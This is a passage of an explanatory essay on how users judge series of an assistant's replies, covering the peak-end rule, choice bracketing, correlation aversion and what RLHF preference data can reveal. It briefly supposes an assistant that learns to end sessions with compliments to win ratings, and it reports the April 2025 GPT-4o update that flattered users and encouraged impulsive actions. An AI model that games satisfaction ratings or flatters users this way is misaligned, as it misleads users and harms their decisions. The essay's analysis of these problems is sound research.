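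Of the 21 students whose reported discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly between the two trials. In a replication where participants did not report their discomfort moment by moment, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain such choices by proposing that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense and final moments, which is now called the *peak-end rule*. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that the length of the episode has little effect on the judgment. In earlier work by Varey and Kahneman, people read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

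| Rule | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 | Series that the rule makes less unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ratings | 15 | 19 | 2-5-8 |
| Mean of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 | 2-5-8-4 |
| Mean of the peak and the end | 8 | 6 | 2-5-8-4 |

As the table shows, this result rules out the idea that people add up the ratings, but not that they average them, since the extra rating of 4 also lowers the mean. The size of the difference fits the peak-end rule better than averaging. An equally weighted combination of peak and end explained 94% of the variance in the judgments of all the series, and including duration explained only another 3%.

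The peak-end rule differs from both criteria because it ignores most of the replies and depends on their order. If the peak is the worst reply, the session 8, 8, 2, 8, 8 has a peak-end score of 5, while the session 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 has a score of 2. Raising an 8 to a 9 in either session would increase the mean but change the peak-end score only if that reply came last.

Medical studies extended the finding to patients. In a study published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman asked 154 colonoscopy patients to report their pain every minute. According to Kahneman and colleagues, pain at the worst and final moments predicted the patients' later judgments well. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on those judgments.

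Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested the effect in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure longer but its end less painful, with pain in the last minutes averaging 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Patients who had the longer procedure later rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others.

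The trial is good evidence that a better ending improves the memory, but it does not show that people judge only by peaks and endings. Across patients, remembered discomfort correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), followed by peak pain (0.44) and final pain (0.33). Duration again hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.10.

### When the average predicts better

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores correlated with overall judgments at 0.58, about as strongly as the plain average did. The beginning of an experience, its trend and its variability had weaker effects, and the effect of duration was close to zero.

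Peaks and endings can correlate with people's overall judgments as strongly as averages do even if people rely on them less, because a series with a high average usually also has a high peak and a good ending. To separate them, a study has to measure how much peaks and endings help predict those judgments once the average is known. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, did this with 1,889 people, who reported their happiness several times a day for four weeks. Afterwards, they all rated how happy they were in general, and 785 also answered one of two more specific questions.

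| Question | Weight of the average | Weight of the happiest moment | Weight of the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| How happy were you over the past four weeks? | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What was your average answer? | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

These are standardised regression weights, so they can be compared within a row. The average had the largest weight in every case. Peaks and endings had a clear effect only on the general question, where including them raised the share of variance explained from 45.7% to 48.1%. When participants had to estimate their average answer, neither the peak nor the ending had a significant effect. Users may therefore weigh average quality and memorable moments differently when a company asks "How satisfied are you with the assistant?" than when it asks "How good was a typical reply?"

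People's judgments also depend on the type of experience and how long ago it happened. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which average feelings predicted memories best for ordinary days, holidays of 2 to 16 days, and complex experiences with many different parts. Peaks and endings mattered more for intense episodes with a clear end. Their influence faded over time, with a change somewhere between three and seven weeks after the experience.

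Using an assistant is usually a mild experience with no clear end, so a user's opinion after a year probably depends more on the overall quality of the replies than on the last one. A frustrating hour trying to fix a broken program is more like the painful episodes in the laboratory, and the user's rating at the end may depend mostly on the worst moment and on whether the program finally worked.

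### Repeated gambles

Choices about gambles show how people judge a series in advance. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin-toss bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but was willing to accept 100 such bets in a row. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson considered the colleague's answer inconsistent. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth that the series could lead to. The colleague would then refuse the last bet whatever the outcome of the first 99, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

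The answer makes sense if the colleague applies utility to the combined result and dislikes losses more than equal gains. Let a gain of x dollars have utility x and a loss of x dollars have utility −2.5x. A single bet is then worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25,

so the colleague refuses it. Two bets together win $400, win $100 or lose $200, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. If utility applies to their total, they are worth

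¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25,

so the colleague accepts. Someone who scored the two bets separately and added the scores would get −50 and refuse. This is the same contrast as between the per-reply criterion and the session criterion, and here a "session" of two bets is enough to reverse the choice.

*On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (Redelmeier and Tversky, 1992) distinguishes *segregation*, judging each gamble by itself, from *aggregation*, judging the combined outcomes. The paper reports that people sometimes reject a single gamble but accept playing it repeatedly. However, when one gamble was singled out from a larger set, people tended to judge it by itself again. Physicians also made different choices when they considered one case at a time than when they took a broader view.

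Psychologists call the grouping of decisions *choice bracketing*. In an experiment Gneezy and Potters published in 1997, students could bet part of a sum of money in each round, with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Students who decided round by round bet about half of the money, while those who had to fix their bets for three rounds at a time, and saw only the combined results, bet about two thirds on the same gambles.

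In 1999, Benartzi and Thaler found a similar effect for retirement savings. University employees who saw how much one-year returns on stocks and bonds varied put about 40% of their hypothetical savings in stocks, while those who saw 30-year returns put in about 90%.

The way a company asks for feedback may have the same kind of effect. A rating button under a reply encourages the user to judge that reply alone, while a question about the past month groups hundreds of replies together. A user who objects to a terse reply when rating it, but is content with a month in which terse and exhaustive replies alternated, has not necessarily changed preferences. The two questions may have prompted different ways of judging, just as the children at Halloween chose more variety when they took both chocolate bars at one house.

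Money also suits aggregation, because a $200 win on one bet covers a $100 loss on another. When results do not add up in this way, grouping them can make people less willing to take a risk. Redelmeier and Tversky found in 1990 that students who considered a single woman with a blood condition recommended a risky but promising treatment more often than students who considered many such women. One patient's recovery does not compensate another for a bad outcome. The gamble experiments therefore show that people can accept bad results as part of a good total, which does not establish that users accept bad replies when the average is good.

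### Trust after a visible error

A single bad result can also change how people judge later ones. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between the forecasts of a statistical algorithm and those of a human, and paid them according to the accuracy of the forecaster they chose. Some participants had first seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes.

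*Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants who had seen an algorithm at work trusted it less than those who had not, and were less likely to choose it over a less accurate human. This was true even of participants who had watched the algorithm do better than the human. People also lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human after both had made the same mistake.

If the participants had compared average accuracy, they would have chosen the algorithm. Strong dislike of individual errors does not fully explain their choice either, since the less accurate human also made errors. After seeing the algorithm make a mistake, they seem to have expected its later forecasts to be less useful. So a wrong answer from an assistant can reduce the benefit of the next fifty correct ones, because the user checks them all or ignores them.

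These experiments used numerical forecasts, but users of an assistant have more ways to respond to an error. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Users who can tell an assistant to correct a reply may be similarly forgiving, although this is a guess based on a different task.

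Most users seem to try to repair the conversation after a dialogue system makes an error. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that when a system misunderstood what users needed, about 64.3% gave it more information, while more than a quarter gave up on it (17.1% switched to a human agent and 9.7% quit). *Effects of User Negative Experience in Mobile News Streaming* (2019) found in a news app's logs that people read for less time and left the session sooner after an article that annoyed or disappointed them.

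Users can leave a session when they choose, which complicates the evidence that the last turn matters most. A bad reply may make a user leave and rate the session poorly, while a good reply may solve the problem and end the session with a high rating. The last reply would then predict satisfaction even if users remembered every reply equally well. An experiment that changed the order of replies in sessions of fixed length could test whether users give the last reply more weight.

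### Remembered satisfaction and the good the user received

Even a perfect model of what users remember might be the wrong target. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial remembered it as less bad, although it involved more pain. Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water for another 30 seconds if offered a dry towel at that moment instead.

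This gap matters for doctors, who can sometimes improve a patient's memory of a procedure by prolonging the pain. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) treats the choice as a moral problem, because the longer procedure causes more pain but the patient judges it less bad. Doctors may have a medical reason to prolong the pain if a better memory makes patients return for later examinations. In the randomised trial, 53% of patients who had the longer procedure returned, compared with 48% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories.

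An assistant could exploit the same gap with less effort. If a company trained it on ratings from the end of each session, it might learn to finish with something pleasant, such as a compliment or an easy success, without helping the user any more than before.

The alternative is to measure *experienced utility*, the quality of each moment as the person lives through it, and add the moments up. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) explain the idea with a series of painful daily injections. If the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two injections, then the total suffering is the sum of the suffering from each. Adding a painful moment always makes this total worse, and adding a pleasant one always makes it better. In symbols, the total is

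Σ sₜ · Δt,

where sₜ is the person's rating at moment t, with zero for a neutral moment, and Δt is the length of the moment.

The sum is meaningful only under the strong assumption that each moment contributes to the total independently of what came before or after it. The ratings must also have a fixed zero and equal steps, so that two minutes at +1 are worth as much as one minute at +2. Earlier events can still matter, but only through their effect on later ratings. For example, if a third pun is less funny because the user has just read two others, its rating must be lower.

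Experienced utility is closer to the per-reply criterion than to the average-level criterion, because it scores the parts before combining them. But it weights each score by time instead of counting every reply equally. Suppose a user spends 10 seconds on an irritating reply, rated −3, and 120 seconds on a mildly pleasant one, rated +1. The mean score per reply is −1, while the sum over time is −30 + 120 = +90.

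Adding scores also differs from averaging them when the number of replies changes. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. Averaging can likewise treat a good addition as a loss. If a user has received nine replies worth 10 points each, a tenth reply worth 8 lowers the average from 10 to 9.8, even though the user has gained another useful reply. The total rises from 90 to 98.

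Moment-by-moment ratings can also miss effects that come later. The pain of holding a hand in cold water is mostly over when the hand comes out, but much of the value of an assistant's advice depends on what happens after the user stops reading. For example, a user may enjoy reading a confident answer about a tax deadline and learn months later, when a fine arrives, that it was wrong. The sum of the ratings includes that harm only if someone is still collecting them at that point and traces the fine back to the reply.

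## What preference data reveal about a user's criterion

Companies collect many judgments about single replies, from paid raters and from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These judgments show what people like in a reply, but not whether a good reply can make up for a bad one, so they don't reveal which criterion a user follows. Training still requires a choice of what to average, and standard methods use the per-reply criterion.

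### What standard training assumes

In RLHF, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt, y and y′, and picks one. The usual model of this choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every reply a hidden score s. The probability that the rater picks y is

σ(s(y) − s(y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The rater picks y over y′ 73% of the time if y scores 1 point more, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 points more. The reward model estimates these scores, and training maximises their expected value, E[s(y)], usually minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

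The score s can be any function of the reply, so it can give 10 points to a reply at detail level 5 and 1 point to replies at levels 2 and 8. Training averages these scores, so its objective is E[s(r)], which has the same form as the per-reply criterion E[u(r)]. The designer never has to choose this criterion, since it follows from scoring each reply separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own training this way: the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate each response, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely. Limits on expected cost, as in Safe RLHF, are an exception because they apply to an average over replies.

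### Two objectives from 2026

Methods that train for several attributes at once mostly maximise an expected weighted sum, so the two criteria agree, as they always do with linear weights. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small set of models that includes a nearly optimal one for every possible set of weights. They write the objective for weights w in two ways:

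E[Σ wᵢrᵢ] − f(π) = Σ wᵢE[rᵢ] − f(π),

where rᵢ is the reply's reward for attribute i, and f(π) is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Apart from the penalty, the left side is the per-reply criterion and the right side is the average-level criterion.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model that takes the user's weights from the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They define the objective as a weighted sum of average rewards, Σ wᵢE[rᵢ], but during training they give each completed reply the reward Σ wᵢrᵢ. They can do this because the average of Σ wᵢrᵢ over replies equals Σ wᵢE[rᵢ].

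The method of Lee and colleagues has a nonlinear step, because it trains most heavily on the weights for which the current model performs worst. But this step compares users with different weights. For any one user, the objective is still a weighted sum of averages.

A set of models that covers all weights can still leave out the model that a user with nonlinear utility needs. In the three-action problem, for example, the set need not include the best model for the per-reply user, which always takes the moderate action (4, 4).

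### Two users who answer alike

Ana and Ben both have the utility function u(a) = 10 − (a − 5)² for detail. Ana follows the per-reply criterion and Ben follows the average-level criterion. When a history consists of one reply, its average is that reply, so

E[u(r)] = u(r) = u(E[r]),

and Ana and Ben assign it the same value.

| Options | Ana's utilities | Ben's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| One reply at level 5, or one at level 8 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
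| One reply at level 6, or one at level 2 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| A history always at level 5, or at levels 2 and 8 in turn | 10 and 1 | 10 and 10 |
| A history always at level 6, or at levels 2 and 8 in turn | 9 and 1 | 9 and 10 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences in utility, so Ana and Ben also make the same mistakes equally often. Any set of comparisons of single replies is as likely to come from Ana as from Ben, so collecting more of them does not help tell the two apart. A reward model trained on Ben's answers would favor an assistant that always writes at level 6 over one that alternates between 2 and 8, although Ben prefers the alternating one.

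The argument assumes that the user judges each reply as if it were the only one. In a short session that began with a reply at level 2, Ben would prefer level 8 next, while Ana would still want level 5. Comparisons made partway through a known history could therefore distinguish Ana from Ben, but the results are easy to misread when the history is long. After 999 replies with an average of 4, a reply at level 8 raises Ben's average to 4.004 and one at level 5 raises it to 4.001. The difference in utility is about 0.006, so he picks level 8 over level 5 only 50.15% of the time, and a designer could mistake him for someone who does not care about detail.

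Applying the per-reply criterion also requires more information from preference data than applying the average-level criterion. Suppose one user's dissatisfaction is a reply's distance from level 5, and another's is the square of that distance. Both always prefer the closer of two replies. Suppose also that one assistant always writes at level 7, while another writes half its replies at level 5 and half at level 8. Under the per-reply criterion, the user with the squared penalty prefers the steady assistant (average utility of −4 against −4.5), but the user with the plain distance penalty prefers the varied one (−1.5 against −2). Under the average-level criterion, both users prefer the varied assistant, because its mean level of 6.5 is closer to 5 than 7 is.

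To apply the per-reply criterion, a designer therefore has to know how much better one reply is than another. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how consistently people choose. It predicts that the user with the squared penalty picks level 5 over level 7 in 98% of cases, and the user with the plain penalty in 88%. But people may also choose consistently because a difference is easy to see, even if it matters little to them.

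### Comparing whole histories

A direct test shows a user two histories with the same prompts and the same average level of detail, one steady and one varied. Ana prefers the steady history and Ben is indifferent. Because indifference is hard to tell apart from carelessness, it is better to move the steady history away from the favourite level. When the steady history is at level 6, Ana still chooses it, but Ben chooses the varied one.

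The tester can also measure how much the variation matters to a user by starting the steady history at level 5 and raising it until the user likes the alternating history just as much. Ben switches to the alternating history as soon as the steady one rises above level 5, while Ana switches only at level 8. A user who switches at level 7, where the steady history is worth 6, loses 4 points from the variation. This user is between the two criteria, since Ana loses 9 points and Ben loses none.

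Comparisons of whole histories cannot reveal a user's criterion if the analysis already assumes one. *Preference Transformer* (2023) notes that earlier work on learning from human preferences commonly assumed that people judge a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions, by the equally weighted sum of its rewards. For histories of equal length, this is the per-reply criterion. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories but simulates the human answers from the difference in summed reward, so those answers could not reveal a user like Ben.

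The model in *Preference Transformer* is more flexible because it lets the reward for a step depend on earlier steps and gives some steps more weight than others. It could describe Ben, because rewards that depend on earlier replies can add up to the utility of an average. To learn Ben's criterion, it would need training data with histories that have similar averages but different spreads.

### The additive-independence test

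Decision analysts have an older test for whether the parts of an outcome contribute to its value independently. Keeney and Raiffa present it in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. For an assistant, the outcome can be a session of two replies, each either at level 5, worth 10 points, or at level 9, worth −6. The user chooses between two coin tosses:

- Matched: both replies are at level 5, or both are at level 9.
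- Opposite: the first reply is at level 5 and the second at level 9, or the other way round.

In both cases, each reply has a 50% chance of being good. The cases differ only in whether good and bad replies occur in the same session. If the session's utility is a sum of one term for each reply, both coin tosses have the same expected utility, so the user should be indifferent between them. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, proved the converse, that if a person is indifferent between all the relevant pairs of gambles, a sum of separate terms can represent that person's utility.

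| How the user judges a session | Matched | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the replies' utilities (Ana) | 2 | 2 |
| Utility of the average level (Ben) | 2 | 6 |
| Utility of the worst reply | 2 | −6 |
| Utility of the best reply | 2 | 10 |

Ben prefers the opposite coin toss because it keeps the average level at 7, which is worth 6. A preference in either direction is evidence against the per-reply criterion, but it does not prove that the user follows the average-level criterion, since someone who needs only one good reply also prefers the opposite coin toss. Indifference does not prove the per-reply criterion either, because an average-level user with linear utility is also indifferent.

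This test works well alongside the comparison of steady and alternating histories because here Ben has the clear preference. In that comparison, Ana has a clear preference and Ben is indifferent when the averages are equal.

Most users would find it odd to choose between coin tosses over replies. A tester could instead ask them to rate the four possible sessions and check whether the two matched sessions have the same total as the two opposite ones. Ana's totals are both 4, while Ben's are 4 and 12. This test works only if equal steps in the ratings mean equal differences in value. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (Delquié and Luo, 1997) offers another test without lotteries. It shows that two judgments about trade-offs are enough for the test, whatever the number of attributes, if the utility function belongs to a common family called multiplicative.

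A tester can also apply the same test to two attributes of one reply, such as detail and warmth, but the result then doesn't reveal the user's criterion. A per-reply user whose utility is detail times warmth would fail the test, even though that user never lets one reply make up for another. To learn about the criterion, the tester has to vary different replies.

### Correlation aversion in the laboratory

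Economists use the term *correlation aversion* for the dislike of having good outcomes arrive together and bad outcomes arrive together. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment on two goods at one time. In 1980, von Winterfeldt asked 18 people about gambles over petrol and ground beef. For example, one gamble gave an even chance of getting both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef or getting neither, and the other gave an even chance of getting only the petrol or only the beef. All but two participants clearly showed correlation aversion.

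Payments at two dates are closer to a series of replies. Andersen and colleagues tested 413 Danish adults, chosen to represent the population, with choices between lotteries that paid out twice. They described the utility of two payments as

E[V^(1−η)/(1−η)],

where V is the sum of the utilities of the two payments, with later ones counting for less. If η is 0, this is an ordinary sum, as for Ana. A positive η means correlation aversion. The estimate was 0.32, significantly above zero.

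A coin toss that pays either 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 kroner at both has an expected total of 3,950 kroner. According to the estimates, people would give up 1,522 kroner of that total to get the same certain amount at each date. Without correlation aversion, they would give up only 910 kroner.

Andersen and colleagues had to solve an identification problem much like the one with Ana and Ben. They needed three kinds of task to separate dislike of risk at one date, impatience and correlation aversion. When they forced η to be zero, their estimate of dislike of risk at one date rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Assuming the per-reply criterion when fitting a reward model could cause a similar error, in which a user's dislike of long runs of similar replies is counted as dislike of the replies themselves.

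Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2018), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a particular formula for utility. They asked 103 students to divide 41 budgets among four assets, each of which paid out on one of two dates if a coin toss had a particular result. They then tested whether any utility function could explain each student's choices, allowing the student to waste up to 5% of each budget. Only 22.3% of students met this standard if they were assumed to be indifferent to correlation, while more than 75% met it if they were assumed to be correlation averse. The second assumption is looser because it also allows indifference, but it excluded few of the nearly 80% of students whose choices met basic standards of consistency.

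People differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, asked 256 students for the cash value of a lottery that paid €5 or €10 at each of two dates. If the payments always match, the total is €10 or €20. If they are always opposite, it is €15. Someone who first adds up the payments in each possible case takes this difference into account, while someone who values the lottery at each date separately and then adds the two values ignores it.

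On average, the students valued opposite payments more than independent ones, and independent ones more than matched ones. But when Rohde and Yu compared matched with independent payments for each student, only 31% to 38% preferred the independent payments, depending on the dates, while 40% to 43% were neutral and 21% to 27% preferred the matched payments. Some of the neutral students may have had weak preferences that the method missed, because it offered only 20 cash amounts between €1 and €20.

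These experiments are good evidence against assuming that every user adds up separate scores for each reply. However, they used money, which people can save from one date to another. A user cannot save the unneeded part of a long reply on Monday to add to a short one on Tuesday, unless both are about the same subject. The differences between students are another reason to test users individually.

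### What else can differ between two histories

Even a careful comparison of histories can mislead if something other than the attribute levels changes along the way.

- *Changing prompts.* If hard questions happen to get the exhaustive replies and easy questions the terse ones, Ana may prefer the alternating history because each reply suits its prompt. The tester should also show a version in which the levels are swapped.
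- *Drifting taste.* Suppose a per-reply user wants level 8 in the first half of the year and level 2 in the second. A history that follows this change scores 10, and a steady level 5 scores 1. The user seems to like variation, but reversing the order lowers the score to −26. Ben would value both orders equally.
- *Learning.* A user who got an exhaustive explanation of a spreadsheet formula on Monday may need only a short reminder on Tuesday. This looks like compensation, but Ana would react in the same way, because Monday's reply changed what she needs. A terse reply about an unrelated subject is a better test.
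- *Memory.* If Ben remembers only the last reply of an alternating history, he judges it by a single level, 2 or 8, and gives it a score of 1, just as Ana does.

Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected people's preferences between short segments of behaviour in a simple task. The value of the situations in which a segment started and ended affected these preferences independently of the segment's summed reward. Similarly, a user may prefer a session because of what it makes possible afterwards. *Preference Transformer* adds that raters usually watch a segment from beginning to end, so earlier events can influence how they rate later ones.

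Data from real use are also hard to interpret because the assistant's choices depend on the user's earlier behaviour. If a user asks for more detail whenever replies get too short, terse and exhaustive replies will alternate in the histories where the user was dissatisfied. Assigning histories at random would remove this dependence.

### Training on whole conversations

Some methods collect feedback on complete conversations instead of comparing single replies. Shani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater often cannot tell how good a reply is before seeing what follows. A clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer but lead to a much better one later. In their method, the rater chooses between two finished conversations.

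One experiment compared training on preferences between whole conversations with training on preferences between single turns. It used a simulated teacher and student, both small language models, while a larger model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences and judged the results. With a teacher of 3 billion parameters, the best conversation-level method beat the single-turn method in 95% of comparisons. With 770 million parameters, it won 72% of them. For the single-turn method, Gemini was instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, but this did not fully replace showing it the outcome. No people took part, so the results show only how well each method matched Gemini's preferences.

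Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep a score for each reply but change what it measures. During training, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the expected quality of the whole conversation:

E[R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)].

The conversation-level score, R, combines success at the task, a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty for length. In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model added unrequested steps, while the trained model first asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the unrequested steps, but R was higher for the questions, which led to a correct program.

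In simulated conversations, CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best comparison model. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Participants also rated the interaction every three turns, and in the later turns their ratings of the original model fell while those of CollabLLM rose. On a separate set of questions, the training raised the share of ambiguous questions that prompted a clarifying question from 16% to 53%, but it lowered the share of clear questions that received a direct answer from 90% to 72%.

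Both methods use a form of the session criterion, since they score each conversation and then average the scores. A conversation's score can depend on more than the average levels of its replies' attributes. For length, Wu and colleagues use something close to an average, because their penalty depends on the total number of tokens the user reads and writes. Three replies of 100, 100 and 1,000 tokens get the same penalty as three of 400, so a short reply can make up for a long one within a conversation.

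Conversation-level feedback can show whether replies compensate for each other within a session, but not whether sessions compensate for each other, because it compares only single sessions, just as reply-level feedback compares only single replies. Two users who agree on every comparison of single sessions can still differ in how they value a month of alternating terse and exhaustive sessions.

The method of Shani and colleagues can also produce a mix of styles when raters judge every conversation separately. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparisons. If raters prefer style A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, any single style loses to another. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is then an even mix of all three. Variation in an assistant's style after such training is therefore not evidence that its users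 follow the average-level criterion.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

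The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favor agreeable replies. The update generally did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

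OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Applying u to the average over replies instead of to each reply would not have solved OpenAI's problem with flattery. If the model flatters users equally in every reply, r does not vary, so E[u(r)] equals u(E[r]). Both criteria then give the model the same score, which is wrong if u assigns too high a value to flattery.

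The scores themselves were more likely at fault, because a thumbs-up button records a user's rating before any later harm from the reply appears. Suppose users give a flattering reply 8 points and an honest one 7, but the flattering reply leads to a bad decision that later does the user 3 points of harm. Subtracting that harm leaves scores of 5 and 7, so the per-reply criterion favors the honest reply.

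Repetition could also have made flattery less welcome. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed, as Fortune reported, that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons but that users hate constant flattery. McAlister's model of variety seeking shows how this could happen. Suppose a user's ideal inventory of flattery is 10 and half of the current inventory remains until the next reply. A rater who starts with no inventory prefers a reply at level 10, which scores 0, to one at level 5, which scores −25. But if every reply is at level 10, the user's inventory before each new reply rises to 10 and the score falls to −100, while an assistant that always writes at level 5 ends up scoring 0. Comparisons by fresh raters would therefore select the assistant that users like much less after a while, even though neither assistant varies its replies. OpenAI's accounts do not show how much of the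 problem came from repetition and how much from flattery that was harmful from the start.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measurements of long-term usefulness. Such measurements can correct the score of a reply that pleases a user at first but harms them later. To also learn the user's criterion, a company would have to compare long-term results between users whose replies had the same average levels but varied by different amounts.

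## Arguments for each criterion in a personal assistant

A designer cannot determine a user's criterion from ratings of single replies, so the designer also has to consider how replies help or harm the user. The argument for each criterion depends on assumptions about these effects, which may not hold for every attribute of a reply.

### The case for the per-reply criterion

The argument for applying utility to each reply has two premises. The first is that the user relies on replies one at a time. For example, someone who asks whether a train ticket is refundable reads the answer and acts on it. The second is that a good reply seldom repairs a bad one. If the answer about the ticket was wrong, an excellent recipe that evening does not bring the money back. When both premises hold, the user gains or loses from each reply separately, so a designer should score each reply and then average the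 scores.

One objection to the first premise is that people often combine several replies before they act. Someone planning a holiday may ask twenty questions before booking anything, and a later reply can mention the visa that an earlier one left out. This is a good reason to judge those twenty replies together, but not to average over a year of replies, because the holiday replies don't help the user fill in a tax form.

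An objection to the second is that some effects accumulate, such as reading time, money spent, one-sided information and lost practice. One extra minute of reading is trivial, but ten a day add up to more than an hour a week.

However, the fact that losses add up over many replies does not by itself refute the per-reply criterion. If every minute the user loses matters equally, the designer can subtract that loss from the score of each reply, and the total will be right. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises nonlinearly with the force of an impact, and the risks from several impacts add up, but many light bumps do not amount to one violent crash. The designer should therefore apply the nonlinear function to the force of each impact before adding the results.

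The per-reply criterion fails when the harm from an extra minute of reading depends on how many minutes the user has already spent. A user with 20 minutes a day for reading may hardly notice the 15th minute but miss a meeting because of the 25th. Lost practice is similar, since skipping one exercise rarely matters but skipping all of them does. In such cases, no score based on one reply in isolation can be right.

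### The case for the average-level criterion

The argument for applying utility to the average over many replies holds only if the same user uses the policy many times, the benefit depends on the total or average, and there are enough uses for the user's actual average to come close to the expected one.

A personal assistant that gives a user 3,650 replies a year seems to satisfy the first premise easily, but only four of those replies may be about tax. If a detailed tax answer can make up only for another tax answer, the relevant number is four. The designer can respond by counting uses separately for each subject, and the premise then holds for the common subjects.

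The premise about totals is harder to satisfy. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé illustrate it with a mining company that supplies several resources to its customers and cares about the average amount of each. The company can store surplus copper until a customer needs it. A user can save the benefit of a reply in this way mainly when it leaves them with something that lasts, such as knowledge or a skill.

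Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, make the same distinction for design problems with uncertain results. They recommend averaging the results before scoring them if the design will run many times and only the aggregate matters, and scoring each result first if every run has to be good.

Tu and colleagues also see a practical advantage in averaging first. The designer can present the averages as an ordinary trade-off between objectives and explain the decision to others, whereas scoring each result requires a utility function from the start. A company could similarly publish its assistant's average detail, warmth and caution before knowing what any user wants. But this convenience is not evidence that one reply makes up for another.

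Even when good replies can make up for bad ones, the average has to get close to its long-run level before the user needs the benefit. If a student gets bad replies before an exam on Friday, good replies next month won't help with the exam.

### The commuting dispute

Researchers have used commuting as an example on both sides. Rodriguez-Soto describes a navigation system that picks a route every day for a commuter who wants to minimise average travel time over months or years, and concludes that SER (the average-level criterion) is appropriate. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé describe a commute that is quick and comfortable on some days and long and unpleasant on others. They point out that even if the averages are acceptable, the average utility of these trips will probably differ from the utility of the average trip. They use this to argue that single trips can matter even when a policy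 runs many times.

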